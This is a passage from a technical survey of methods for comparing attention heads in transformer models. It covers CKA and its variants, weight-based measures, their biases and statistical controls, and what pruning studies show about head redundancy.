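We can also apply CKA to weight matrices instead of activations. For two value matrices from the same model, the 768 coordinates of the residual stream then serve as the inputs. If we left out the centring and first replaced each matrix with perpendicular unit vectors that span its column space, linear CKA would equal the projection kernel divided by 64. CKA on the raw matrices is therefore similar to the projection kernel but gives more weight to strong directions. Those strengths depend on $M$, so stretching a head's internal coordinates can change its score, but rotating them cannot.

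Ruzzetti, Ranaldi and colleagues (2023), in *Exploring Linguistic Properties of Monolingual BERTs with Typological Classification among Languages*, raised a different objection. CKA compares the relations between the rows of a matrix. This makes sense for activations, where each row is an input, but in a weight matrix the columns matter too. Their variant, biCKA, places each matrix and its transpose in a larger matrix and applies CKA to that:

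$$F(W) = \begin{pmatrix} W & 0 \\ 0 & W^\top \end{pmatrix}, \qquad \mathrm{biCKA}(W_1, W_2) = \mathrm{CKA}(F(W_1), F(W_2))$$

They used it on BERT-type models, an earlier kind of transformer, each trained on one of 13 languages. They compared whole-layer matrices, with all the heads joined together, to test whether languages with similar grammar had models with similar weights. The rank correlation between grammatical similarity and weight similarity was highest, at 0.66, for the attention output matrix in layer 5.

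For a single head, biCKA makes the symmetry problem worse. Suppose a head has $W_V = \begin{pmatrix} 2 & 0 \\ 0 & 1 \end{pmatrix}$, and we rotate its value vectors by 90 degrees and correct $W_O$ so that the head's output stays the same. The rows of $W_V$ keep their lengths and the angle between them, but its columns swap lengths. If we leave out the centring for simplicity, CKA between the old and new $W_V$ is 1, but biCKA is 0.74.

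Comparing rows between separately trained models is also unreliable, because the models may use different coordinates for the residual stream. It is therefore unclear why the BERT weights should correlate with grammar. Models of related languages might share training choices that leave similar marks on their weights, and Ruzzetti and colleagues acknowledge that comparing weights could amount to comparing training texts. They trained the models for the EU languages further on 50,000 sentences translated into all of those languages. This raised the correlations with syntax by 0.18 on average in layers 2 to 6, which is some evidence for their reading. Within a single model, it is simpler to compare two heads using their QK and OV products, whose rows and columns both refer to the residual stream.

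### A test on heads with known roles

Yamagiwa and colleagues tested several of these measures on GPT2-small using indirect object identification, a task in which the model has to complete sentences like "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to" with "Mary". Wang and colleagues had already identified the important heads for this task. With the additions described earlier, 36 of the model's 144 heads had a label.

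The first test used all 9,504 pairs of a head in an earlier layer and a head in a later one. Each measure ranked the pairs by comparing the earlier head's output matrix with the later head's query, key or value matrix. The test was whether the heads in the top pairs tended to have labels, and the score was the area under a precision-recall curve. At each point in the ranking, precision is the fraction of the heads found so far that have a label, and recall is the fraction of all labelled heads found so far. A random ranking would score about 0.25, because a quarter of the heads have labels.

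| Measure | Output to query | Output to key | Output to value | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Projection kernel | 0.446 | 0.451 | 0.289 | 0.395 |
| Composition score | 0.227 | 0.352 | 0.215 | 0.265 |
| Linear CKA on weights | 0.337 | 0.323 | 0.409 | 0.356 |
| Procrustes similarity | 0.328 | 0.269 | 0.428 | 0.342 |

Procrustes similarity measures how closely two matrices match after the best rotation or reflection. On the value pairing, Procrustes similarity and linear CKA clearly beat the projection kernel, which is barely better than chance. Both of the better measures depend on the sizes of the raw weights, so the sizes that training produced in GPT2-small may contain useful information, even though they are arbitrary in principle. If so, we could keep that information without the arbitrariness by taking the strengths from the singular values of the OV product.

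The composition score and the projection kernel rank all pairs of heads similarly, with rank correlations between 0.84 and 0.89. But among pairs in the top 3% on either measure, the correlations fall to between −0.25 and 0.19. Researchers usually draw their circuit diagrams from the top pairs, so the diagrams depend heavily on the choice of measure.

A measure scores well on this first test if it finds heads that matter to one task, whether or not the two heads in a pair do the same job. A second test came closer to checking for shared jobs by comparing matrices of the same type across all 10,296 pairs of heads. The projection kernel was higher for a randomly chosen pair with a shared label than for a randomly chosen pair with no shared label about 81% of the time, compared with 72% for linear CKA. So heads with the same role tend to read and write in overlapping subspaces.

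However, the overlap is a poor way to find such heads. Pairs with a shared label are rare (only 15 of the 10,296 are pairs of induction heads), and the projection kernel's average area under the precision-recall curve was 0.047. That is well above chance, but most of the top-ranked pairs would still be false positives. Depth may also explain some of the overlap, because many of the heads that copy the correct name are in late layers, and heads in neighbouring layers may use similar directions whatever their roles.

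Linear CKA dropped nearly to chance in the same-type test on two other small models. It scored 53% on BLOOM-560M and 51% on Qwen2-0.5B-Instruct, while the projection kernel scored 87% and 78%. CKA's success on GPT2-small therefore gives little reason to trust it on the raw weights of other models.

### How different the heads in a layer are

The projection kernel treats the query and key matrices separately. O'Neill, Clancy and colleagues (2026), in *Low-Rank Key Value Attention*, compared whole QK products instead. They were looking for a way to save memory by giving all the heads in a layer a common key matrix and value matrix, plus a small correction for each head, and they wanted to know whether this makes the heads more alike. If $A_i$ is the QK product of head $i$, their similarity is the cosine

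$$s_{ij} = \frac{\mathrm{tr}(A_i^\top A_j)}{\lVert A_i \rVert_F \, \lVert A_j \rVert_F}$$

It ranges from −1 to 1. No change of coordinates inside a head affects it, as long as the QK product itself stays fixed.

They then summarised each layer's table of similarities with an effective rank, which is roughly the number of independent heads in the layer. To compute it, divide the eigenvalues of the table by their sum, treat them as probabilities, and raise $e$ to the power of their entropy. Two perpendicular heads have an effective rank of 2, and two identical heads have an effective rank of 1. O'Neill and colleagues also computed a centred version, which first subtracts the average QK product from every head. For models with 2.5 billion parameters and 18 heads per layer, the effective ranks as percentages of the number of heads were:

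| Type of attention | Uncentred | Centred |
|---|---|---|
| Standard, separate keys for each head | 98.9% | 94.0% |
| Common keys with low-rank corrections | 98.3% | 93.5% |
| Grouped-query | 95.4% | 91.7% |
| One key head for the whole layer | 86.2% | 91.0% |

Different heads' QK products in a standard layer are nearly perpendicular. If every pair of heads were equally similar, 98.9% would correspond to a cosine of about 0.04. Even when all the heads have identical keys, 86.2% corresponds to only about 0.17, because each head still has its own query matrix.

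O'Neill and colleagues use the centred figures to measure how far heads specialise around a common baseline. But subtracting the average removes one dimension, so 18 heads can reach at most 17 out of 18, or 94.4%. This limit accounts for most of the drop from 98.9% to 94.0%, and the standard layer is almost at the maximum. Subtracting the average also removes anything that all the heads have in common, so the centred figure would still be 94.4% if every pair of heads had a cosine of 0.5.

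Only the layer with a single key head improves with centring. O'Neill and colleagues interpret this as the heads compensating for shared keys by making their queries more diverse. The figures show that these heads have a common component and differ mainly in the rest, but not that the queries became more diverse because the keys are shared. The centred figure is also still lower than for standard attention.

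### From weights to behaviour

Heads with nearly perpendicular QK products can still attend to the same tokens. To see why, suppose the attending and attended tokens have independent random vectors, with uncorrelated coordinates of mean 0 and variance 1. The cosine between two QK products is then exactly the correlation between the scores that the two heads assign. Real residual-stream vectors vary more in some directions than in others. If $\Sigma$ is their covariance matrix, and we keep the other assumptions, the correlation becomes

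$$\frac{\mathrm{tr}(A_1 \Sigma A_2^\top \Sigma)}{\sqrt{\mathrm{tr}(A_1 \Sigma A_1^\top \Sigma)\;\mathrm{tr}(A_2 \Sigma A_2^\top \Sigma)}}$$

Take two heads in two dimensions with the QK products

$$A_1 = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & 0 \\ 0 & 1 \end{pmatrix}, \qquad A_2 = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & 0 \\ 0 & -1 \end{pmatrix}$$

The cosine between them is 0. If the tokens' first and second coordinates have standard deviations of 3 and 1, the two heads' scores have a correlation of $80/82 \approx 0.98$. Both heads use the coordinate that varies most in the same way, so they give almost the same scores even though their weights look unrelated.

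Two heads can also have a high cosine and still behave differently. If we change the top-left entry of both matrices from 1 to 3, the cosine rises to 0.8, but on texts where only the second coordinate varies, the two heads give exactly opposite scores. The products determine what a head would do with any given vectors, but not which vectors the model will produce.

Franco and Crovella (2024), in *Sparse Attention Decomposition Applied to Circuit Tracing*, looked at which parts of a QK product a head uses. They ran GPT2-small on 256 prompts for the indirect object task and examined cases where a head gave more than half of its attention to one token. In each case, they split the score into contributions from the pieces of the product's singular value decomposition, then discarded the largest set of contributions that added up to zero or less. Typically 20 or fewer pieces remained, and often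 two or three.

These small numbers are weaker evidence than they seem, because small positive contributions cancel out negative ones. The same rule would keep only about four of 64 random numbers whose sum was one standard deviation above zero. Stronger evidence comes from tracing the remaining pieces back through the model, which generally led to heads that earlier work had already connected, along paths that affected the model's answers.

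Franco and Crovella also found that the relevant pieces depend on the input. Two heads could therefore agree on every prompt where the relevant pieces are ones they share, and disagree on other prompts. We couldn't identify those prompts from a single measure of similarity between the heads' products.

Despite this limit, weights can provide good hypotheses about a head's role. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* describes how to multiply a word's embedding by a head's OV product and see which next words the result makes more likely. If a head turned "France" into "Paris" and "Japan" into "Tokyo", we might guess that it supplies capitals. *Inferring Functionality of Attention Heads from their Parameters* (2024) presents MAPS, a general method for inferring roles from weights without running the model. MAPS can measure how strongly each head implements a given operation, or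 list a given head's most prominent operations. It found heads that earlier studies had already identified, as well as new heads with similar operations. This is good evidence that weights can reveal what a head is able to do, but knowing how often the head does it on ordinary text requires running the model.

Yamagiwa and colleagues compared the subspaces that attention heads in GPT2-small read from and write to. Head 7 in layer 4 stood out because it reads from directions that many earlier heads write to, and writes to directions that many later heads read. They guessed that it mainly attends to its own position and passes information along, and its attention patterns confirmed this. Head 6 in layer 10 was harder to interpret. Many of the words most strongly associated with its write subspace are about politics, but it was not clear that the head makes such words more likely. They also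 checked the outputs of heads on a large collection of web text but found no meaningful interpretation.

### Behaviours that span several heads

So far we have compared one head with another, which assumes that a head is the right unit. Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues (2026), in *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, tried to decompose a model without this assumption. They split each weight matrix of a four-layer language model with 67 million parameters into a sum of rank-one matrices, which they call subcomponents. They joined the heads in each layer, so a query subcomponent reads one direction from the residual stream and can affect the queries of every head. They used optimisation to search for subcomponents such that the model needs only a few of them on any input, and its output stays almost the same even if an adversary chooses which of the others to remove. This search uses text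 as well as weights.

In the attention layer that Bushnaq and colleagues examined, every query and key subcomponent had weight in more than one head, and most had some weight in every head. They call this weak evidence that the computations themselves span several heads. A subcomponent's size within a head depends on the head's coordinates, but whether it is exactly zero does not.

For stronger evidence, Bushnaq and colleagues studied how heads attend to the previous token. Head 1 in layer 1 best fits the usual label of "previous-token head", but several other heads in the layer also attend substantially to the previous token. They traced much of this attention to one query subcomponent and one key subcomponent, both active on almost every token. To measure how strongly the two interact in a given head, they combined the subcomponents with the RoPE rotation at each distance, which gives a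 number that does not depend on the head's internal coordinates. The interaction was strongest at short distances in several heads. Removing the query subcomponent sharply reduced attention to recent tokens in all the heads that had attended there strongly, while removing any other query subcomponent had no distinguishable effect on that attention.

The same query subcomponent also works with a key subcomponent that is active mainly on punctuation, newlines and some common words. Together they direct attention in most of the heads towards earlier boundaries in the text. So head 1 does more than attend to the previous token, which receives only around 60% of its attention.

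To test whether the heads that attend to the previous token also move the same information, Bushnaq and colleagues then compared the subspaces that the heads' OV products read from and write to, giving more weight to directions in which the data vary more. The read subspaces overlapped about as much as random ones or slightly less, and the write subspaces about as much or slightly more. They describe these effects as very weak, and the results come from one layer of one small model. One explanation they offer is that several heads can together read more information from the previous token than a single head could. The heads would then have similar attention patterns because they share part of a query-key mechanism, but they would write different information.

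## What a CKA score shows about function

Linear CKA is a common way to compare what two heads do on real text, but it only measures how similarly they arrange the same tokens relative to one another. The heads can have opposite effects even if their arrangements match, and the same effect even if their arrangements differ.

### High scores for different functions

Let head B be a sign-flipped copy of head A, with the same attention pattern but an output of $-o_i$ wherever A writes $o_i$. The minus signs cancel in every dot product:

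$$(-o_i)(-o_j)^\top = o_i o_j^\top$$

The written outputs of A and B therefore have a CKA of exactly 1, although the two heads push every prediction in opposite directions. This could arise in practice, since trained models contain heads that lower the logit of the token they attend to.

We could follow A's OV product with any rotation of the residual stream, not only a sign reversal, and the CKA would still be 1. If A copies the word it attends to, the rotated head might write vectors unrelated to that word. Within one model, we can easily detect this difference by taking the cosine between the two heads' outputs at each position. The cosine is −1 for the reversed head and close to 0 for a typical random rotation. For heads from separately trained models, we would first have to align the residual streams.

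A high score can also come from a small part of what the heads write. Suppose the outputs of two heads share one direction with variance 100, and each head's output also varies in 20 directions of its own, each with variance 1 and independent of everything in the other head. The shared direction is the only source of covariance between the heads, so

$$\mathrm{CKA} = \frac{100^2}{100^2 + 20 \times 1^2} \approx 0.998$$

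A sixth of each head's variance has no counterpart in the other head, but this lowers the score by only 0.002 because CKA squares the variances. The score would be 0.83 if the shared direction had a variance of 10, and 0.05 if it had a variance of 1. Later layers need not weight directions by variance in the same way. A later head could read from one of the 20 small directions and not from the large one.

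*Reliability of CKA as a Similarity Measure in Deep Learning* (Davari, Horoi and colleagues, 2022) describes earlier work in which Ding and colleagues removed the low-variance directions from a real network's representations. The CKA score between the original and altered representations barely fell, even when the removal made a classifier trained on those representations significantly less accurate.

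This problem especially affects attention heads because many of them put most of their attention on the first token when no other token is relevant. Such a head writes nearly the same vector at every position where it is inactive in this way, and something different at the few positions where it is active. Centring subtracts the average output but leaves the difference between inactive and active positions.

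For example, suppose two heads are active on the same 10% of tokens. In each head, the average active output is 10 away from the parked output, and the active outputs also vary in 20 other directions with variance 1, independently of the other head. Over the whole text, the contrast has a variance of $0.1 \times 0.9 \times 100 = 9$, and each of the other directions has a variance of 0.1. The CKA is $81 / (81 + 20 \times 0.01)$, or about 0.998 again, even though the heads have only their active positions in common. If we kept only those positions, the score would fall to about zero.

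The vector at the first position can also inflate CKA. If it is far from all the others in both heads, it creates a shared direction, and CKA tends to 1 as the distance grows, whatever the heads do with the remaining tokens.

### Low scores for the same function

In the two-dimensional example earlier, stretching a head's value vectors and undoing the stretch in $W_O$ lowered the CKA between the original and stretched vectors to 0.34 without changing the head's output. CKA can get arbitrarily close to zero in this way. *Contravariance Theory* (2026) constructs two representations, each an invertible linear function of the other, whose CKA is $2M/(M^2+1)$, which approaches zero as $M$ grows. The same construction works inside a head. If two uncorrelated value coordinates have variances of 100 and 1, we can divide the first coordinate by 10, multiply the second by 10, and adjust $W_O$ to keep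 the head's output the same. The variances swap, and the CKA between the old and new value vectors is $200/10{,}001$, or about 0.02.

To compare the heads' functions, we should therefore use quantities that don't depend on the coordinates inside each head. These are the attention pattern, the written output $o_i$, and the vector $x_j W_V W_O$ for each token $j$, which is what the head would write if it attended only to that token.

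Comparing all three is useful. Two heads may have unrelated written outputs because they read different tokens, even though they would do the same thing with any given token. Comparing the vectors $x_j W_V W_O$ would show this similarity.

CKA can still be misleadingly low when it compares what the heads write. *Discovering alternative solutions beyond the simplicity bias in recurrent neural networks* (2025) shows mathematically that irrelevant noise can lower the CKA between otherwise identical representations. In a transformer, this noise could be anything a head writes that no later component reads. For example, if two heads write the same values along one direction with variance 1, and one also writes noise with variance 100 along an unread direction, their CKA is about 0.01.

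### When the function fixes the representation

In *Not all solutions are created equal*, Braun, Grant and Saxe (2025) studied how function relates to representation in a network with two linear layers, which is simple enough to solve exactly. The first layer turns an input into a hidden vector, and the second turns the hidden vector into an output. With the attention pattern held fixed, a head's $W_V$ and $W_O$ form the same kind of pair.

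Braun and colleagues derived formulas for all the weights that achieve the lowest possible training error. Most of these solutions place almost no constraint on the hidden vectors. In one example, they chose weights that give the right outputs even though the hidden vectors of the training items, plotted as points, form the shape of an elephant. When they took random walks through the solutions that compute a single function, the correlation between the tables of hidden similarities fluctuated unpredictably. Two networks can also have identical hidden vectors but compute different functions if their second layers differ.

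There are two important exceptions. If the weights have the smallest possible sum of squares, the training data completely determine the dot products between hidden vectors. The same holds for the solutions that are least sensitive to random noise in the weights. For suitably scaled noise, the expected loss is proportional to

$$\lVert H \rVert_F^2 + \lVert W_2 \rVert_F^2 + \text{constant},$$

where $H$ contains the hidden vectors and $W_2$ is the second layer, so robustness to this noise favours small hidden vectors and small output weights. Robustness to noise in the inputs does not have this effect, and neither does good performance on new data.

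The two exceptions generally lead to different tables of dot products, so a network with minimal weights will look somewhat different from one with minimal sensitivity to weight noise, even if they compute the same function. The tables are the same if the inputs are uncorrelated and have equal variance.

Braun and colleagues found similar freedom in a nonlinear network trained to recognise handwritten digits. They changed its weights until the hidden activations for 1,024 images resembled a picture of two elephants, while the predicted class of every training image stayed the same. The network's confidence in each class could still change, so this is a loose notion of "same function". But they could also disrupt the table of similarities with changes that preserve the network's output exactly.

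The theorems of Braun and colleagues do not apply directly to attention heads, because they assume that a linear network's hidden layer is at least as wide as its input or output, whichever is narrower. A network that wide can reach the same solution as ordinary linear regression, and the theorems build on that fact. A head generally can't reach that solution, because its value vectors are much narrower than the residual stream it reads from and writes to.

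However, if we already know a head's OV product, we can work out what minimal weights imply for its value vectors. Suppose the product has rank 64 and the singular value decomposition $U S V^\top$, where $S$ is the diagonal matrix of its 64 singular values. All the ways to split it into two factors have the form

$$W_V = U S^{1/2} M, \qquad W_O = M^{-1} S^{1/2} V^\top$$

for some invertible $M$. If we write $G = M M^\top$, the sum of squared weights is

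$$\lVert W_V \rVert_F^2 + \lVert W_O \rVert_F^2 = \mathrm{tr}\big(S\,(G + G^{-1})\big)$$

Each eigenvalue $g$ of $G$ is positive and contributes $g + 1/g$, which is at least 2 and equals 2 only when $g = 1$. The sum is therefore smallest when $G$ is the identity, which means that $M$ is a rotation or reflection. The dot products between value vectors are then

$$X W_V W_V^\top X^\top = X U S U^\top X^\top$$

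$M$ cancels, so two heads that read the same inputs, have the same OV product and have minimal weights must have value vectors with a CKA of 1. In the two-dimensional example, the sum of squared weights is 4 for both the original head and the rotated version, but 102 for the version stretched by 10, so the stretched version does not have minimal weights.

For these heads with minimal weights, a CKA below 1 on the value vectors proves that their OV products differ. The products can also differ when the CKA is 1, because the last formula doesn't include $V$, which contains the directions the head writes to. For example, reversing the sign of $V$ reverses the head's effect but doesn't change the dot products between value vectors.

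The same reasoning covers weight noise if we apply it to the product $X W_V W_O$ and minimise $\lVert X W_V \rVert_F^2 + \lVert W_O \rVert_F^2$. The table of value dot products is then the matrix square root of the corresponding table for the vectors $x_j W_V W_O$. In grouped-query attention, several output matrices share one $W_V$, so the minimal $W_V$ depends on the OV products of the whole group. Two value heads could therefore differ even if a query head in one group had the same OV product as a query head in the other.

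Weight decay, a common training technique, penalises large weights, but how close it brings real heads to this minimum is an empirical question.

### Outliers and deliberate manipulation

CKA became popular quickly after 2019, and researchers used it to draw conclusions about network width, transfer learning and forgetting. Davari and colleagues then tested how easily the score can change when a network's behaviour doesn't. They proved a theorem about two copies of the same representation, where we move part of one copy a distance $c$ in some direction. Let $S$ be the points that stay in place and $\rho$ their share of the total, which is at most one half. As $c$ grows,

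$$\mathrm{CKA} \to \frac{\rho}{1-\rho}\cdot\frac{\lVert \text{mean of } S \rVert^2}{\text{mean squared length of all points}}\cdot\sqrt{D}$$

Here $D$ is the effective dimension, which is the square of the sum of the variances along the principal directions, divided by the sum of the squared variances. It equals 10 if the points vary equally in 10 directions and not at all in others.

Moving one point away from the rest is the special case where $S$ contains a single point. With 10,000 tokens, an effective dimension of 100 and an outlier that started at a typical distance from the centre, the limit of CKA is about 0.001. So the first token of a text could make two similar heads look unrelated if its vector is an extreme outlier in one head and ordinary in the other.

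In an experiment on an image classifier, Davari and colleagues moved some of the representations in a direction that did not affect how well a linear classifier could separate the classes. CKA between the original and altered representations quickly fell towards zero, although the same linear classifier remained more than 90% accurate on both. Moving a single image's representation also lowered the score drastically, but it had to be moved much further.

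They also fine-tuned a network to produce whatever CKA scores they wanted between its layers while keeping its outputs close to the original ones. They could make the grid of scores look like a Christmas tree or a carrot. The network's accuracy was 85.9% before fine-tuning, 85.5% after they raised all the scores, and 85.4% after they lowered them.

These experiments show that a CKA score alone guarantees nothing about function. They give less evidence about how often the score is misleading in practice, since ordinary training doesn't aim for particular CKA scores. Davari and colleagues acknowledge that some of their transformations may not occur in many applications. They recommend more caution when nobody knows or controls how a model was produced, and suggest using several similarity measures together.

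The outlier problem also occurs without manipulation. Davari and colleagues cite a 2022 study in which Nguyen and colleagues examined large image models whose later layers all seemed very similar. The similarity came from a few dominant data points.

### Too few tokens

Linear CKA also tends to be too high when the number of tokens is small. Murphy, Zylberberg and Fyshe (2024), in *Correcting Biased Centered Kernel Alignment Measures in Biological and Artificial Neural Networks*, give an approximation for the score between two matrices of unrelated random numbers. If both have $N$ rows and $P$ columns, it simplifies to

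$$\mathrm{CKA} \approx \frac{P}{P + N + 1}$$

For a head's 64-dimensional value vectors, unrelated random data would score 0.24 with 200 tokens and 0.006 with 10,000. The head's written outputs also span at most 64 dimensions, so the relevant width is no larger for them. Comparisons of whole residual streams are affected much more. With 200 samples and a stream width of 4,096, unrelated random data would score 0.95. *From Representations to Computational Trajectories* (2026) raises this problem for methods that use CKA to detect whether one language model derives from another, one of which uses 200 samples.

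The bias comes from the diagonals of the two tables of dot products. A vector's dot product with itself is always positive, while unrelated random vectors in many dimensions are nearly perpendicular, so both tables look roughly like multiples of the identity matrix, and therefore like each other. Debiased CKA corrects for this using a formula that Kornblith and colleagues included in an updated version of their paper. Its scores range from −1 to 1 and are close to zero for unrelated data.

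Murphy and colleagues compared image classifiers with recordings of brain activity from people looking at the same images. For magnetic recordings, ordinary CKA gave equal scores whether they paired each recording with the right image or shuffled the pairs. Debiased CKA was close to zero in both cases, so the ordinary score had reflected the shape of the data rather than a shared response to the images. For functional MRI scans, a small positive debiased score remained when the scans were paired with the right images.

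With enough data, the debiased score is close to zero when the samples are mismatched. *Hidden Activations are not Enough I* (2026) used 25,000 samples to compare representations of width 1,024 or 2,048, and the score was at most 0.00054 after the pairs were shuffled. For ordinary CKA, *Objective drives the consistency of representational similarity across datasets* (2024) reports stable linear scores between vision models with 10,000 images. That number doesn't carry over directly to tokens, because neighbouring tokens share much of their context. Ten thousand tokens from ten long texts contain less independent information than 10,000 tokens from 10,000 texts.

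Debiased CKA still has some bias. *Centered Kernel Distance* (2026) notes that no unbiased estimator of CKA exists, and that one common estimate can be substantially below 1 when it should equal 1. In *Estimating Neural Representation Alignment from Sparsely Sampled Inputs and Features*, Chun, Canatar and colleagues (2025) found that a popular corrected estimate can be arbitrarily small for perfectly aligned representations when researchers sample the neurons as well as the inputs. The sampling of neurons matters mostly for brain recordings, because we can record all 64 coordinates of a head unless we choose to save only some.

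### Two heads that read the same residual stream

Even with unlimited text and no bias, two unrelated heads in the same layer would usually have a CKA above zero. If two tokens have similar vectors in the residual stream, most heads will give them similar value vectors, because every head applies a linear map to the same input.

We can estimate how large this effect is for two heads whose value matrices consist of independent random numbers. Let $D$ be the effective dimension of the (normalised) residual stream over the texts. Comparing the expected sizes of the numerator and denominator of CKA gives approximately

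$$\mathrm{CKA} \approx \frac{d_h}{d_h + 1 + D}$$

With a head dimension of 64, the baseline depends on $D$ as follows:

| Effective dimension of the stream | CKA of value vectors in two random heads |
|---|---|
| 5 | 0.91 |
| 20 | 0.75 |
| 100 | 0.39 |
| 768 (equal variance in every direction) | 0.08 |

This formula resembles the one for small samples but doesn't depend on the number of tokens, so collecting more text doesn't help. Debiasing doesn't help either, because the similarity is real, though it reflects what the heads receive rather than what they have learned to do with it. The same estimate applies to written outputs if the two heads also share an attention pattern and the rows of each $W_O$ are perpendicular and equally long. $D$ then refers to the attention-weighted averages of the residual stream.

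The baseline also approaches 1 as the head dimension grows. Kornblith and colleagues found that CKA between image classifiers approaches 1 as the networks get wider. Training may well make wide networks more alike, but CKA between random linear maps of the same input would rise with width in a similar way.

In *Deconfounded Representation Similarity for Comparison of Neural Networks*, Cui, Kumar and colleagues (2022) showed the effect of shared inputs on CKA in image networks. They made two random networks by adding a lot of noise to all the weights of a trained one. On 20 images, the first layers of these random networks had a CKA of 0.99, higher than the 0.95 between a trained network and a version of it fine-tuned on similar images. Twenty images are far too few for a reliable score, so small-sample bias probably also contributed. Davari and colleagues also found high CKA between the early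 layers of a network trained on correct labels, one trained on random labels and an untrained one, although the features in those layers looked drastically different.

Cui and colleagues correct for this by computing the table of dot products between the inputs and subtracting the best-fitting multiple of it from each representation's table. They then apply CKA to what remains. This lowered the score of the random networks to 0.43 and that of the trained ones to 0.72, so the trained networks now scored higher, as expected. In a larger test on the standard CIFAR-10 test images, they checked how often pairs of trained networks scored significantly higher than pairs of random ones. With the correction, the proportion rose from 24% to 50% when averaged over the blocks of the network, and from 0% to 100% in the third and fourth blocks.

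For attention heads, this correction can remove too much. If two heads copy the residual stream almost unchanged from the tokens they attend to, their similarity to the input is part of their function, and subtracting it would leave mostly small differences. A safer approach is to keep the ordinary score and compare it with the scores of random heads.

### Controls for comparing heads

We can build such a random head by keeping a real head's attention pattern and replacing its OV product with a random one that has the same singular values. Doing this many times to both heads in a pair, with independent random directions, gives the range of scores that the shared residual stream and the attention patterns produce on their own. We should attribute a real pair's similarity to what the heads have learned to write only if the pair scores clearly above that range.

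Shuffling is a different control. Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026), in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, describe a general procedure that works for any measure of similarity:

1. Compute the score for the correctly matched data.
2. Shuffle the rows of one representation and compute the score again, repeating this perhaps 200 times.
3. Sort all the scores, including the real one, and use the 95th percentile as a threshold $\tau$.
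4. Report $(s - \tau)/(1 - \tau)$ for a real score $s$ above the threshold, and zero otherwise.

For example, a score of 0.5 with a threshold of 0.24 becomes 0.34, while a perfect score remains 1. This rescaling corrects for small samples but not for the shared residual stream, because shuffling also destroys the match between the heads' inputs. Two random heads in the same layer would therefore easily pass the test.

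The procedure assumes that rows are interchangeable if the representations are unrelated. Tokens within a text are not interchangeable, and Gröger and colleagues say that grouped data need shuffles that preserve the grouping. With texts of equal length, we could shuffle whole texts and leave each token at its position. First tokens would then still line up with first tokens, so the threshold would also include similarity that comes from position alone. The comparison is worth repeating without the first token, and again using only positions where at least one head attends mainly to tokens other than the first.

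Searching many pairs for matches requires a stricter threshold than testing one. GPT2-small has 10,296 pairs of heads, so about 515 would pass a 5% test by chance even if no pair were related. Gröger and colleagues apply the same shuffle to every pair, record only the highest score in the table, and base the threshold on the maxima from many shuffles. If we report the best match for each head, or the average of the ten best pairs, we should compute the same statistic after every shuffle.

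Researchers still disagree about how to calibrate a maximum. Gröger and colleagues examined the claim that vision and language models develop more similar representations as they become more capable. After they calibrated the highest linear CKA between any two layers, its correlation with the language models' capability fell from 0.86 to 0.45. Shi, Han and colleagues (2026), in *From Plato to Aristotle*, reply that the calibration may have caused this drop. The chance level of a maximum rises with the effective dimension of the representations, and in one family of language models calibration turned a trend of 0.68 into −0.85. When they compared fixed layers instead, the trend kept its original sign. For heads, this suggests choosing some pairs in advance where possible, for instance by using their weights. Another option is to find matches on one set of texts and report their scores on a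 new set.

A CKA score also needs to be checked against what the model does. *Data-Free Metrics Don't Work* (2026) tested how well several measures track a network's accuracy after one of its layers is reset to its initial weights or to new random ones. Linear CKA distinguished the two kinds of reset, but it predicted accuracy less well than activation disagreement and Jensen–Shannon divergence did.

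In *Fine-Tuned Transformers Show Clusters of Similar Representations Across Layers*, Phang, Liu and Bowman (2021) used CKA to show that the later layers in two types of fine-tuned language model had very similar representations of the token used for classification. If those layers changed little, removing some of them should do little harm. The researchers tested this by removing the top four layers from one model that classified reviews, and its score fell only from 96.1 to 95.5. In a third type of model, where later layers had dissimilar representations, removing even one or two layers hurt performance badly.

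Heads need a different test from layers. Similar representations in successive layers suggest that the layers in between add little, but two heads that write the same output may both add a lot, and removing one would halve their joint contribution. To test whether they do the same job, we would have to replace one head's output with the other's and measure how the model's predictions change.

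## Heads within one trained model

All the heads in a model are trained on the same texts with the same objective, and those in one layer also receive the same input vectors, so we might expect many of them to end up alike. They often attend to similar positions. We know much less about whether their outputs are also similar, because few researchers have measured this in a way that doesn't depend on each head's arbitrary coordinates.

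### Similar patterns and removable heads

In 2019, Clark and colleagues found that BERT heads in the same layer often had similar attention patterns. *VTrans* (2024) describes a comparison of such patterns that adds up the Jensen–Shannon divergence, a measure of how different two probability distributions are, over the tokens in a dataset. The heads of the original BERT clustered by layer. After pruning removed half of the heads, those left in the first four layers were more spread out. *VTrans* treats heads as redundant if they repeatedly attend to the special token at the start of the text, to the current token, or broadly to all tokens.

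Heads with similar attention patterns can still differ in important ways. *Quantifying LLM Attention-Head Stability* (2026) scores how common a head is within its layer by the average cosine similarity between its attention pattern and those of the other heads. Suppose that at some position two heads each give 90% of their attention to the first token and the remaining 10% to a token that the other head ignores. The cosine similarity between their attention weights at that position is 0.81/0.82, or about 0.99, although the heads may get all their useful information from the tokens they don't share.

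Pruning experiments also suggested that some heads are redundant. *INCRT* (2026) reports that Voita and colleagues removed 38 of 48 heads from a translation model and lost only 0.15 points of BLEU, a standard score for translation quality, and that Michel and colleagues found BERT often needed just one head per layer. *Complementary Attention Head Pruning for Efficient Transformers* (2026) reports that early studies also found heads with specialised roles, such as tracking position, syntax or rare words, and that many unspecialised heads were safe to remove.

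But a model can often work without a head, even if no other head duplicates it. *Garbage Attention in Large Language Models* (2026) identifies heads that put surplus attention on the token marking the beginning of the text, and uses this pattern to choose which heads to prune. Removing these heads does little harm because they contribute little to the model's output.

The test may also miss what a head does. If removing a head raises the loss by 2 on one token in a thousand and changes nothing else, the average loss rises by only 0.002. In *Fewer Heads, Fewer Memories* (2026), pruning heads that looked redundant on a language-modelling benchmark preserved or improved performance on that benchmark, but cut the reproduction of memorised text by 44% to 94% across three models. Finally, other heads may take over when one is removed, even if they did something else before.

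Methods that let one head stand in for others give more direct evidence of similarity. *ProxyAttn* (2025) speeds up attention over long texts by using a few proxy heads to estimate which tokens matter. In a test with a 128,000-token context, one proxy could represent all 32 heads of a Llama model, while a Qwen model needed about four. This suggests that the useful tokens are roughly the same across heads, but heads may still weight those tokens differently and take different information from them. *CHAI* (2024) groups heads with similar outputs and reports more redundancy in the later layers of LLaMA-7B. Its method reduced accuracy by at most 3.2%.

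### Aligning keys and values

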